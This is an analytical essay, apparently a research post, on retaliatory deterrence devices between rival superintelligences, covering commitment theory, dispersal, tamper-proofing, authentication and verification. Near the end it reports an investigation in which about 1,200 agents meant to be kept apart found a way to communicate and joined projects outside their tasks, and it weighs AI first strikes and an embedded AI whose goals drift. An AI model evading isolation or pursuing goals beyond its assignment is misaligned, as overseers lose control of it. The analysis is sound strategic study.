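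This is a problem for deterrence because a promise to retaliate is also a threat. A rival might resolve to ignore it and become the program that always attacks. If the victim predicts this, its willingness to retaliate no longer prevents the attack, and holding back may now be the better choice under the same theory that supported retaliation. Neither theory settles which side should give way, and both sides might try to commit first.

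Many philosophers reject functional decision theory. Wolfgang Schwarz objects that faring better does not make a choice rational, since a predictor can reward irrational people. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* discusses a harsher case, in which an agent can see a live bomb in the left of two boxes. A predictor that errs once in a trillion trillion times put the bomb there because it expected the agent to choose the right box. Under functional decision theory, the agent should take the left box anyway, because that policy almost always turns out better. An agent that retaliates after deterrence has failed is in much the same position.

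Schwarz is nevertheless somewhat sympathetic to the idea that an ideally rational agent needs some capacity to bind itself. A rival only has to know which decision theory the victim follows, not which theory is correct, and a superintelligence might follow functional decision theory even if it is mistaken.

### When the rival cannot trust what it reads

The rival may find it difficult to tell which theory the victim follows. Tennenholtz's programs contain no loops, so they always finish, and anyone can work out what they do. A superintelligence would be far more complicated, and there may be no short proof of how it would respond to an attack. The rival could test a copy of the victim in a simulated attack, an approach that *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* recommends for programs that are hard to interpret. But the rival would have to obtain a copy first, and the copy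 might recognise the simulation and behave differently.

Partial knowledge of an opponent's code may be enough to deter an attack. Duclaux and colleagues also modelled programs that receive a belief about their opponent instead of its code. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, greater transparency led to more cooperation. The retaliation game is a different problem, but the rival in the two-move game is deterred if it thinks retaliation is at least about 9 per cent likely. A one-in-five chance that the victim's code is what it appears to be is therefore enough to stop it from attacking. If the prize were much larger, the rival would have to be more certain of retaliation to be deterred.

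The victim may also show false code. In Tennenholtz's setting, a shared computer receives the programs and runs them, so each player reads the program that will actually run. Rival superintelligences have no such computer unless they build one together. A victim that would never retaliate gains 100 by convincing the rival that it would, so it has a strong incentive to display a retaliatory program while running another. The display alone is therefore almost no evidence that the victim would retaliate.

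Even genuine code may change after the rival has read it. After an attack, a victim that can edit itself saves 10 by deleting its retaliation rule. An agent that follows functional decision theory would not want to delete it, but the rival has to be confident that the agent will still follow that theory after the attack.

MacIntosh's proposal to change preferences is more durable. If the victim comes to value retaliation at 20, retaliating gives it −90 instead of −110, and it no longer has a reason to delete anything. Lewis thought such an implanted desire might fit badly with the agent's other desires. The desire could also be dangerous, because an agent that likes retaliating has less reason to check carefully whether it was really attacked.

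A separate mechanism is therefore still useful when minds are hard to inspect. A rival can check a ten-line firing rule far more easily than a superintelligence's mind, but it must also be able to confirm that the rule controls the weapons and that the owner cannot override it.

### A surviving copy or a fixed mechanism

Agents that can read each other well enough do not need a device to make their willingness to retaliate credible. An attack could still leave the victim unable to retaliate, but a copy of the agent may be enough to solve that problem if it is out of the attack's reach and has weapons it can still use. The copy would have all of the original's knowledge, whereas a British submarine commander has at most a short letter from the dead prime minister. It would also have the same disposition to retaliate, so a rival that had read the original would not need to read the copy separately.

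A copy can also use judgement, like a human officer but unlike a fixed mechanism. After an explosion, it could wait for better evidence and work out who was responsible.

The copy could also bargain. Suppose the attacker offers to return what it seized and pay compensation, which would leave the attacker with −5 and the victim with −60. Both prefer this to retaliation, which would leave them with −100 and −110 respectively. The attacker would still have done better with peace, which gives it 0, so a rival that expects such a settlement has no reason to attack. A copy that accepts only settlements that leave the attacker worse off than peace deters the attack as a fixed mechanism would, and may avoid retaliation if deterrence fails. But the copy has to know what the attacker really gained, and the attacker has to keep its side of the bargain after the copy stands down.

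If the copy is less strict, bargaining undermines deterrence. An attacker could offer terms that leave the victim with −80 and itself with +5. The victim would then do better by accepting than by retaliating, so a rival that expects it to accept will attack. A fixed mechanism avoids this problem because it cannot accept offers.

Persuasion is a greater danger, and readable code makes it worse. A rival that can read the victim's code well enough to trust its threat may also be able to run that code. It could then test arguments, offers and lies on simulated copies until it found some that prevented retaliation, before attacking. The victim could limit this danger by letting the copy in charge of retaliation decide only whether an attack took place and who was responsible, while a fixed rule determined the response. The rival would then have to deceive that copy about the facts, because offers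 and appeals to mercy could not change the response.

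## Surviving a first strike by dispersing the device

A fixed mechanism or a backup copy is useless if the first strike destroys it. The usual protection is to build many units and place them so that an attacker cannot destroy them all at once. Cold War strategists studied what dispersal costs and how it fails, and most of their calculations apply to any dispersed device, whoever owns it.

### The four links

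A second strike succeeds only if four things happen:

1. Some units survive the attack.
2. The surviving units learn that an attack has taken place.
3. They fire.
4. The payload reaches something the attacker values.

These links are survival, detection, firing and effect. Automation strengthens only firing. Suppose survival has a 90 per cent chance, detection 80 per cent and effect 70 per cent, and a human commander would fire half the time. Retaliation then succeeds about 25 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7). A device that always fires doubles this to about 50 per cent, the most that automation can achieve. If the rival's defences improve until only one payload in ten gets through, even the automatic device succeeds only about 7 per cent of the time, which is below the threshold of about 9 per cent needed to deter the rival in the two-move game.

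Detection matters more for an automatic unit because it has no commander to tell it about an attack and must find out by itself. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes the argument that AI would make early-warning systems less likely to miss a real attack. But that improvement would come from better analysis of sensor data, which would help a human commander just as much.

### Twenty hidden units

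Suppose the owner hides 20 units, and a first strike has an 80 per cent chance of disabling each one, independently of the others. The chance that it disables all of them is 0.8²⁰, or 1.2 per cent, so the chance that at least one survives is 98.8 per cent. A group of units can therefore be reliable even if each one is quite vulnerable.

However, if any one unit can fire the device, a false alarm at a single unit can set it off. Suppose each unit has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm in a given year. With 20 units, the chance of a false firing is about 0.2 per cent a year, or nearly 10 per cent over fifty years.

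The owner could require three units to agree. There are 1,140 ways to choose three units from 20, so the chance that three raise a false alarm in the same year is about 1,140 × (1/10,000)³, or roughly one in a billion. But at least three units must then survive the attack, which has a probability of only 79.4 per cent. The owner would need 38 units to get back to 98.8 per cent. The units would also have to communicate after the attack, and the attacker could jam their signals or use them to locate the units.

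Requiring agreement also makes the device more sensitive to improvements in the attacker's weapons. If the chance of disabling each unit rises from 80 to 95 per cent, the chance that at least one of the 20 survives falls to 64 per cent, while the chance that at least three survive falls to 7.5 per cent.

Adding units works only if the owner can afford them. Wohlstetter compared a bomber squadron costing half a billion dollars over five years with a missile costing perhaps $16 million that could destroy it at its base. Even allowing for missiles that missed or failed, he thought the attacker had a cost advantage of about ten to one, so bombers could not be made safe by "brute numbers". Small hidden units might do better, because the attacker also has to pay to find them.

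### Common flaws

The 98.8 per cent figure assumes that the units fail independently. A shared flaw, such as a software error, could disable every unit at once. The table shows the effect of a 30 per cent chance that the rival knows of such a flaw and uses it.

| Units | At least one survives, no common flaw | At least three survive, no common flaw | At least one survives, 30% chance of a common flaw | At least three survive, 30% chance of a common flaw |
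|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67.2% | 5.8% | 47.1% | 4.1% |
| 10 | 89.3% | 32.2% | 62.5% | 22.6% |
| 20 | 98.8% | 79.4% | 69.2% | 55.6% |
| 50 | Over 99.9% | 99.9% | 70.0% | 69.9% |

The chance of survival cannot exceed 70 per cent, however many units the owner builds. If one surviving unit is enough, going from 20 units to 50 adds less than one percentage point.

Distance does not protect the units from a shared software flaw either. Wohlstetter pointed out that dispersed bases need only enough space between them that one bomb cannot destroy two, but a software flaw could make units on different continents fail in the same second. To protect against this, the owner has to make the units different from one another. If it builds ten units to each of two designs, and each design has an independent 30 per cent chance of a flaw, the probability that at least one unit survives is about 86 per cent,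 compared with 69 per cent for 20 identical units.

A flaw shared by all the units can also trigger the device. If an error that makes every unit report an attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring each year, the annual chance of a false firing is at least 1 in 10,000, not one in a billion. Requiring three units to agree doesn't prevent this, because all 20 would agree. The owner could require agreement between units of different designs, but a flaw that disabled either design would then prevent retaliation.

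A superintelligence might be better than human engineers at inventing dissimilar designs and finding flaws in them. But if it designed every unit itself, its blind spots could appear in all of them. If the units were copies of itself, they would be even more likely to fail together, since an argument or input that disabled one copy would probably disable the rest.

### When an isolated unit should fire

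A hidden unit that has lost contact with its owner needs a firing rule it can apply alone. It could fire when a regular signal from the owner stops. Goldstein and Salib suggest that states might build dead hands of this kind, which launch unless someone cancels the launch with a cryptographic code at regular intervals. Alternatively, the unit could fire only on positive evidence of an attack, such as nuclear explosions.

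| Event | Fire when the signal stops | Fire on evidence of attack |
|---|---|---|
| A nuclear strike destroys the owner | Fires | Fires if the sensors still work |
| A rival disables the owner through its software | Fires | Stays silent |
| A rival captures the transmitter and keeps sending the signal | Stays silent | Fires only if the sensors detected the attack |
| The transmitter breaks down in peacetime | Fires falsely | Stays silent |
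| A nuclear weapon explodes by accident | Stays silent | May fire falsely |

The signal rule covers attacks that nobody foresaw, because the unit needs no information about what happened to its owner. Its weakness is that signals also stop for many harmless reasons. Suppose the owner sends a signal every day, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing to arrive. A unit that fires after one missed signal has about a 31 per cent chance of firing falsely within a year. If it waits for three missed signals in a row, and the failures are independent, the chance is below one in a million. But a broken transmitter could easily be down for three days, and all the units rely on the same transmitter, so a single breakdown could trigger them all. A longer wait reduces this risk but gives an attacker more time to hunt for the units.

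The evidence rule is safer in peacetime, but it detects only the kinds of attack its designers thought of. Kahn's computer, which counted nuclear explosions, would not have reacted to a rival that quietly took control of the government's computers. This gap matters more between superintelligences, because a first strike against software may not involve any explosions. The owner could add other kinds of evidence to the rule, but each addition would create another way for the device to fire by mistake.

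Perimeter required both explosions and a silent leadership. Requiring both makes a false firing less likely, but it lets a rival prevent retaliation by blocking either one. If either condition is enough to fire the device, retaliation is more certain but false firings are more common. A rival can also spoof the signals under either rule.

### Recall and distance

The owner may later want to recall its units, perhaps because it has signed a treaty or found a flaw in the design. If it keeps a list of their locations, a rival that steals the list can find them all. If it keeps no list, it has to broadcast the recall and hope that every unit receives it. Adding units makes the device more likely to survive a first strike, but it also makes a complete recall less likely. If each unit has a 99 per cent chance of receiving the broadcast, there is an 18 per cent chance that at least one of the 20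 units will miss it. With 1,000 units, it is almost certain that some would.

Requiring three units to agree reduces this risk, because the chance that three or more of the 20 miss the message is about 0.1 per cent. Alternatively, each unit could shut down permanently unless the owner renews its authority. Missed messages would then be harmless, but a rival could disarm the whole system by jamming the renewals.

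Recall is even harder once a unit has fired. Wohlstetter noted that American bombers flew towards their targets under orders to turn back unless told to continue, but nobody could reliably call back a missile. He concluded that a government would need much clearer evidence before launching missiles than before sending bombers.

A superintelligence could also put units in space, where distance would protect them from a first strike on Earth but delay both detection and retaliation. Radio signals take a little over a second to reach the Moon, between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, and about four hours to reach Neptune. A unit near Neptune would therefore learn of an attack four hours late, and would wait about eight more hours for an answer to any question it sent to Earth. Its payload would take much longer to arrive. The Voyager 2 probe took twelve years to reach Neptune, and even a far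 faster craft would give the attacker time to build defences or move whatever the payload was meant to destroy.

### An attacker with backups

The payload deters an attacker only if it destroys something the attacker values and cannot easily replace. A government that cares about its citizens is therefore easier to threaten than an AI with backups. A commenter on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that an AI might accept losing 99 per cent of its own side if the enemy was completely destroyed, because the remaining 1 per cent could restore the lost AIs from backups and rebuild without opposition. The post's author replied that agents which can recover in this way need a much smaller military advantage before they are willing to attack.

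By the earlier formula, *G*/(*G* + *L*), an AI that would gain 990 from an unpunished attack and lose 10 from a punished one attacks unless retaliation is at least 99 per cent likely. The chance that at least one of the device's 20 units survives is only 98.8 per cent, so the device would not deter this AI even if detection, firing and effect were certain.

Wohlstetter raised a milder version of this problem. The Soviet Union lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and recovered extremely well, so he warned against assuming that its leaders would see every retaliatory strike as the end of their country. The LessWrong post raises the concern that states could also become harder to deter, because a government with an automated economy would have less practical reason to protect its population.

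However, the reader's argument assumes that the attacker destroys its enemy completely. If the victim has backups too, some may survive, and the attacker may face the same competitor again. If that prospect reduced the attacker's gain from 990 to 10, the threshold would fall from 99 to 50 per cent. Backups also need computers and electricity. A superintelligence that had to spend a year rebuilding both could fall behind a third party that had stayed out of the war, and that delay might matter more to it than losing most of its copies.

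### Would advanced AI defeat second strikes or restore them?

The 80 per cent chance of disabling each unit was an assumption. Writers disagree about how likely an attacker with advanced AI would be to disable a unit, and nearly all of them have been thinking of nuclear states.

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Govind Pimpale (2026) of the Foundation for American Innovation argues that second strikes could fail. He argues that retaliation has been hard to prevent mainly because prevention costs too much. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the side building missiles has the advantage. He expects that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten or more. If only one side had these savings, it might build interceptors for $100,000 each while its rival still paid $1 million per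 missile.

Pimpale's longer analysis, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, estimates that a country with a large enough lead in AI would need two to five years to turn that lead into the ability to disarm a rival. He doubts that any defence could stop an intact arsenal, but he thinks a strong one could stop the few dozen missiles left after a first strike. The four links are therefore not independent, because a strike that destroys most of the units also makes the remaining payloads easier to intercept.

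Pimpale then asks whether the weaker country could save itself with a doomsday weapon set off on its own territory. He considers this a practical threat. The stronger country would probably survive, but it might lose a few million people, which could be enough to deter it. He also calls such weapons "a wasting asset". Their owner has to announce them to deter the rival, but the rival can then use the time to protect itself, which gradually weakens the deterrent. The rival might also destroy them in a first strike, and countries outside the conflict, which would have everything to lose, might impose sanctions on the owner.

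*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes, less drastically, that a large technological lead would probably make a disarming strike possible, but that its success would be too uncertain to justify the risk. Nuclear weapons would therefore mostly give a country time to make its second strike more resilient. China could probably do this because it has its own AI industry. Russia and the smaller nuclear powers could not, so they would eventually lose their independence, perhaps through economic decline and political pressure without any attack.

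Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, are more confident that deterrence will hold. On the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026, they argued that an attacker would have to destroy nearly everything at once, with a plan it could never rehearse against the real target. The defender could make this harder with cheap measures such as decoys, and would not need AI as good as the attacker's. They accept that deterrence could become fragile if AI improved faster than states could adapt. Some improvements, such as better analysis of intelligence a state already collects, might also be invisible to the country under threat.

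In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy lists a similar argument without fully endorsing it: even an early superintelligence might leave dozens of warheads able to retaliate. Delaney still thinks there is about a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence.

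*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) weighs a nuclear first strike much as the earlier formula does, with the threat of retaliation deterring the attacker. The paper argues that the race to build AGI has no such deterrent, because the winner would dominate the loser so completely that a second strike would be impossible. But this assumes that the loser could not retaliate, which is the point Pimpale, Winter-Levy and Lalwani are debating. A retaliatory device that the loser built and hid before the race was decided might still work afterwards.

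Part of the case for stable deterrence does not apply to superintelligences. Winter-Levy and Lalwani rely partly on slow bureaucracies, public opinion and moral norms, which might not restrain an AI system. Their technical argument applies better, because a superintelligence could not rehearse a first strike against the real target either, although it might trust its simulations more than a president would. Pimpale's argument depends on one side having a large lead. Two superintelligences of similar ability could both build interceptors and missiles cheaply, and the retaliator would still need only a few of its units to succeed. Dispersal therefore looks more promising between near equals than for a system that has already fallen behind.

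Even near equals would have to keep their devices up to date, which states do slowly. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that the United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031. A superintelligence could build faster, but units hidden well enough to survive would be hard to upgrade, because any upgrade channel would give a rival another way to reach them. It might have to keep adding new units as the old ones became easier to destroy. Old units that it could not recall would stay armed, with sensors and firing rules designed for an earlier rival.

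## Making the device tamper-proof and proving it to a rival

A rival that cannot destroy every unit may still be able to stop the device from firing, so the owner wants it to be tamper-proof. Calling a device tamper-proof means little without specifying the opponent it must resist. For example, according to Ross Anderson's *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of his textbook on security engineering, American engineers believed that even someone with a captured nuclear weapon, its drawings and the skills of a national laboratory could not detonate it without the code.

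A superintelligence building such a device faces a rival superintelligence at least as clever as itself. The device is tamper-proof against that rival if it would still fire after an attack whatever the rival did to it, short of destroying all its units. This standard is much harder to meet than the one for human weapons. The United States has competing agencies try to break into its weapons, and their experts are about as good as the designers. A superintelligence cannot hire testers cleverer than itself, and its rival can keep studying the design for years after it is finished.

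Tamper-resistant hardware has often failed even against human attackers, who are easier opponents than a superintelligence. Anderson and Kuhn reported in *Tamper Resistance* that attackers routinely broke smartcards. Even a chip that a government signals agency had called "the most secure processor generally available" was vulnerable.

### Five ways to silence a device

A rival can defeat a device without destroying it in at least five ways.

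| Method | What the rival does | Main defence | What the defence assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking | Jams or cuts the links between sensors, units and payload | Several separate links | The rival cannot block them all at once. |
| Spoofing into silence | Feeds the sensors signs of peace during an attack | Different kinds of sensor | The rival cannot imitate peace on all of them. |
| Forging a stand-down order | Sends an order that seems to come from the owner | Authentication codes | The rival cannot steal the key or break the code. |
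| Corrupting construction | Plants a flaw in a part, a program or a design tool | Inspection | The inspectors would recognise the flaw. |
| Waiting for decay | Attacks once batteries, chips or sensors have worn out | Maintenance | Maintenance does not let the rival in. |

The Stuxnet virus infected the machines that controlled Iran's uranium centrifuges and made the centrifuges speed up and slow down until about 1,000 of the 4,700 had broken. Iran's output of enriched uranium fell by 30 per cent in 2009, but nobody discovered the virus until 2010. Iran could at least see its output falling, but a retaliatory device produces nothing in peacetime, so its owner might have no sign that a rival had disabled it.

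More inspections may help less than the owner expects. If five inspectors each miss one fault in ten, and their mistakes are independent, all five should miss the same fault only once in 100,000 times. Anderson writes that the US Air Force reasoned this way until 2007, when a crew flew six live nuclear warheads to Louisiana by mistake. Handlers, ground crew, a driver, a control centre and a navigator should each have caught the error, but some skipped their checks and others relied on the rest. Copies of one superintelligence might not skip checks, but they could all overlook the same flaw.

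Maintenance can expose a device's secrets. Early nuclear locks needed new power supplies, and a technician who opened one might learn its code, so designers gave different codes to different batches of weapons. A device that nobody opens avoids this risk, but it has to work after decades without repair.

### Nuclear locks fail in the wrong direction

The lock on an American nuclear weapon, called a permissive action link, prevents anyone from arming or launching the weapon without a code (US Department of Defense, *Nuclear Surety*). According to Bellovin's *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (2004), a principle behind such locks is to keep the vital secret outside the lock, so that an attacker who takes it apart cannot learn how to arm the weapon. A device that retaliates by itself lacks this protection because it must contain everything it needs to fire.

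The bigger problem is how the weapon responds to interference. Some American weapons sense tampering and automatically destroy their own critical parts, which makes a stolen bomb useless to the thief. The same design would defeat the purpose of a retaliatory device, because a rival who wanted to disable it would only have to tamper with it.

The owner could instead build the device to fire if anyone tampers with it, as in *Dr. Strangelove*. But an earthquake or a corroded cable might look like tampering and set it off. A safer design would have the unit report interference to other units. If the report got through, they could treat it as one piece of evidence among several.

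A lock on a nuclear weapon can be useful even if it only delays an intruder, because soldiers may be on their way to recover the weapon. The Department of Energy's *Use Control* defines its subject as "precluding or delaying" an unauthorised detonation. Delay is less useful for a unit hidden on the seabed, where there are no soldiers nearby to recover it.

### What codes protect

A stand-down order lets the owner cancel retaliation, but the rival could try to forge one. The usual protection is an authentication code. According to Gustavus Simmons in *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes*, authentication aims to confirm who sent a message and that nobody has since altered, repeated or delayed it.

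Some codes are secure however much computing power the attacker has. In Anderson's example, a commander sends a subordinate a three-digit number. An even number means "attack Russia" and an odd number means "attack China". Every genuine order leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by 337. An enemy who knows the scheme but not the secret remainder has a 1 in 337 chance of forging an order, and a faster computer would not improve those odds. Each key is safe for only one message, though, because an enemy who sees the genuine order 012 can add 337 to get 349, which also passes the test but changes the target from Russia to China.

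A superintelligence is no better than anyone else at guessing a random number, so a long one-time code could stop it from forging orders to the device. But the device must store the secret key to check an order, and a rival that opens a unit might read it. With a digital signature, the device needs only a public key, which can check orders but cannot create them. However, signatures are secure only if the rival cannot solve a particular mathematical problem.

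The owner must also decide how the device responds to wrong codes. Bellovin notes that American locks permanently disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts. A rival could disable a retaliatory device with the same feature by repeatedly sending it wrong codes. If the device instead ignores all further orders after too many wrong attempts, the rival cannot disable it this way but can prevent the owner from ever recalling it. The owner could also build the device without a stand-down order, so that a rival has none to forge, but then the owner could not recall it either.

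A code also does not guarantee that a message is true. If a rival isolates a seismometer from the ground, the seismometer's report that nothing has happened will be authentic but wrong. In *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, Simmons asked how two countries that expect each other to cheat could both trust a monitoring system, but he assumed that the system itself was sound and considered only tampering with its data. For monitoring nuclear tests, engineers proposed putting the sensors in steel tubes and setting them in concrete so that they would probably detect anyone digging towards them, though this protects only one kind of sensor against one kind of interference.

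### What a proof covers

Suppose the owner proves that the device's software sends the firing signal whenever at least three sensors report an explosion and no valid stand-down order has arrived. A proof checker such as Lean can confirm every step, and the rival will not find an exception, however clever it is.

However, the proof is about a model of the device, which assumes that sensor reports arrive and signals travel along the wires. If the real sensors can't detect an attack or a wire has corroded, the device won't retaliate, even though the theorem is still true.

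A theorem may also leave out something important. The one above, for example, does not rule out a program that fires when no sensor has reported anything. The cryptographer Matthew Green warns in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that machine-checked proofs are very sensitive to how the theorem is stated, so human experts often have to check the statement. For a superintelligence's device, the rival would also have to check the theorem's statement.

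Anderson gives an example of a weakness that a model can leave out. Engineers built a control device for American airborne command posts that would blow itself up to protect its codes. Tests showed that chip fragments a millimetre across survived the explosion, so programmers rewrote the software to store each key in two parts, more than a millimetre apart. A proof about the original software would not have revealed the problem, because it depended on how chips break. A superintelligence would know more physics than those engineers, but its rival might know some physics that it did not.

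### Evidence from 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement in December that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". A retaliatory device that relied on the affected cryptography would have been vulnerable from its first day, even though its owner had good reason to trust it. The two companies are moving their own systems to newer standards by mid-2027, but a sealed device that accepted no updates could not make that change.

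The announcement does not show that every code will fail. The weaknesses do not affect the American post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics, and one-time codes do not depend on a hard problem. Humans designed the affected codes, and a superintelligence could design better ones. But a rival of similar ability would be attacking them, and nobody knows which side would have the advantage.

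Newer codes are not always safer. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, though no working system was at risk. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes Green's more hopeful view that, in the best case, such attacks will give people real confidence in the mathematical problems that survive them.

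Relying on others to find a code's flaws works well when researchers publish their attacks. A rival superintelligence that broke the code would keep quiet, so the owner would learn of flaws only from its own attempts to break it, and couldn't tell a secure code from one the rival had secretly broken.

Isolation can fail too. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and many then joined projects outside their assigned tasks. They communicated through a shared service for installing software, so the incident does not show that AI can escape from hardware with no shared channel. A buried unit might have far fewer channels, but it would still need sensors to detect an attack, and a rival can try to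 influence it through them.

### If the device contains an AI

An AI inside the device could recognise kinds of attack that a simple firing rule would miss, but its goals would have to stay fixed for as long as the device was in place. It might come to value peace above retaliation, or accept a good argument for holding back, and the rival could then attack without retaliation. It might also come to see ordinary competition as an attack and fire without cause. Even a 1 per cent chance each year of such a change would add up to about 39 per cent over fifty years.

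If the owner stopped the AI from learning after construction, new experiences could not alter its goals, but the AI also could not learn about new kinds of spoofing. Fixed goals do not guarantee predictable behaviour either, since the AI could still meet a situation that nobody tested. The agents in the METR investigation may have had the same goals throughout and found a way of pursuing them that their developer had not expected.

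A rival would also need evidence, year after year, that the AI's goals were still the same.

### Proving that it works without showing how to defeat it

Giving the rival the drawings and a tour of every site would be the most convincing proof, but it would also help the rival most in defeating the device.

Arms control has a similar problem. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) models a deal in which one state promises not to arm and another monitors it. Monitoring has to reveal enough to make cheating too risky, but not so much that the monitoring state would gain more by attacking or building up its own forces than by keeping the deal. If no level of monitoring meets both conditions, no deal is possible, even though both states would be better off with one.

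Coe and Vaynman find this problem in several historical cases. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections, because it thought the United States would use the findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it feared German rearmament. The most successful agreement of the period limited large warships, which spies could count without inspections.

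To prove that a weapon is absent, an arms inspector may have to search a whole country, whereas the owner of a retaliatory device has to prove that a weapon is present and can choose what to show. But any secrets that leak in the process are about the deterrent itself. The table gives an invented example.

| What the owner shows | Rival's belief that the device is real | Chance that a real device would still fire | Rival's estimate of retaliation |
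|---|---|---|---|
| An announcement only | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| Some units | 60% | 70% | 42% |
| Everything | 99% | 10% | 10% |

In the two-move game, retaliation has to be more than about 9 per cent likely to deter the rival, and even the announcement is enough to achieve that. If the rival had more to gain and the threshold were 30 per cent, only partial openness would deter it. If the threshold were 50 per cent, nothing would, which corresponds to Coe and Vaynman's impossible deal.

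The United States once tried to prove how many missiles it had without revealing where they were. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) dates the plan to 1978. Trucks would move 100 missiles at random among 1,000 silos, so that a Soviet first strike would have to destroy all 1,000. A Soviet sensor in each silo would report whether the silo held a missile, which needed only one bit of information. A digital signature would show that the report was genuine.

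The sensor could have used its signature to reveal which silo it was in. Some signature schemes use a random number, and the sensor could have tried different numbers until the signature contained a hidden message. Ten bits are enough to identify one silo among 1,000, so the Soviet Union could have aimed at 100 silos instead of 1,000. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union ever used the system.

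The owner of a dispersed device might instead give the rival 100 sealed envelopes, each containing the location of one unit, and let the rival open any ten and inspect those units. If 30 of the 100 units were fake, the chance that all ten would be real is only about 2 per cent. The other 90 locations stay secret. But a rival that took the ten units apart would learn the design of the rest, including any flaw they all shared.

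### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston give the example of Alice, who wants to prove to Bob that two bags hold the same number of marbles without telling him the number.

1. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. In each pair, both buckets hold the same large, random number of marbles.
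2. Bob picks nine pairs and counts the marbles to check that each pair matches.
3. Alice pours one bag into each bucket of the last pair.
4. Bob counts both buckets. If the totals match, so did the bags.

Bob never learns how many marbles the last two buckets held at the start, so he cannot work out from the totals how many were in the bags.

Glaser and colleagues apply this to nuclear warheads, with detector readings in place of marbles. The host secretly loads two sets of detectors with identical random values. Neutrons then pass through a reference warhead into one set and through the inspected warhead into the other. Each result looks random by itself, but the two results match if the warheads match. In simulations, comparing the results showed when someone had removed material or substituted another metal. In a later version, the inspector chooses at random which detectors to use on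 which object. Glaser (2015) says the inspector's confidence rises from 50 per cent after one round to 95 per cent after five, because a cheating host would have to be lucky every time. *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (2016), from MIT, describes another system that checks an object's structure and composition without revealing either.

This only partly solves the problem for a retaliatory device. The method shows that an object matches a reference the inspector already accepts as genuine. A warhead from a deployed missile could serve as that reference, but a rival has never seen a genuine example of a superintelligence's secret device. A match also does not show that the device is connected to its payload, that it will still work next year, or that the owner has no hidden way to switch it off.

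Software is more promising. Glaser and colleagues note that any mathematical proof can be converted into a zero-knowledge proof. An owner could therefore prove to a rival, without revealing the program, that it follows a published firing rule. The rival would still need evidence that the device runs that program and no other.

### Is doubt enough?

A defender of automated retaliation could reply that an imperfect device is enough if it leaves the rival in doubt. In the two-move game, the rival would attack only if it were at least 91 per cent sure that it could disable every unit. The rival also cannot test its method on the real device without risking discovery or setting the device off.

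This is a good reply when the rival has little to gain from attacking. The owner can then leave some flaws unfixed and some facts unproven, and may be safer keeping them secret. The reply is weaker over long periods, because the rival chooses when to attack and needs to be confident only once. If the rival has a 2 per cent chance each year of finding a method it trusts, its chance of finding one within fifty years is about 64 per cent.

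The rival may also wrongly believe that it can disable the device. A senior signals intelligence official from a nuclear power outside NATO once told Anderson that his country "had the drop on" a regional rival. Anderson did not know whether this was true, but he thought such beliefs could weaken deterrence either way. A superintelligence that wrongly believed it had disabled the device would attack, and the device would fire. The owner could prevent this by showing that the rival's method would fail, but only if it knew which method the rival planned to use.

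## False firing and what it costs

A device that no rival can disable may still fire when nobody has attacked. Nuclear planners have long faced the risks of both failure and false firing, which the political scientist Peter Feaver called the always/never problem. As Narang describes it, states want their nuclear weapons always to work when they choose to use them and never to go off otherwise.

Measures that prevent false firing usually make retaliation less certain, and vice versa. If a launch needs codes from two officers, one rogue officer cannot start a war, but killing either officer prevents retaliation. Delegating launch authority allows retaliation even if the leadership is killed, but Arceneaux (2023) argues in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* that giving it to junior commanders early in a crisis makes unintended escalation more likely. A satellite that detects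 launches by the heat of missile engines also picks up natural sources of heat, so making it more sensitive reduces missed launches but increases false alarms.

Better equipment can reduce both kinds of error, but with given equipment an owner can reduce one only by accepting more of the other. With automated retaliation, the owner makes that choice when it writes the firing rule, perhaps decades before the alarm.

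### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, had a run of serious false alarms in the years before 1981. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's auditor, lists five of them.

| Date | What the system reported | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| 3 October 1979 | A missile launched from a submarine | A radar picked up an old rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit. |
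| 9 November 1979 | A mass attack | Test data simulating an attack got into the live display. |
| 15 March 1980 | A missile that might hit the United States | Soviet forces launched four missiles in training, and one had an unusual path. |
| 3 June 1980 | Changing numbers of missiles | A computer chip failed. |
| 6 June 1980 | Missiles again | The same chip failed while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault. |

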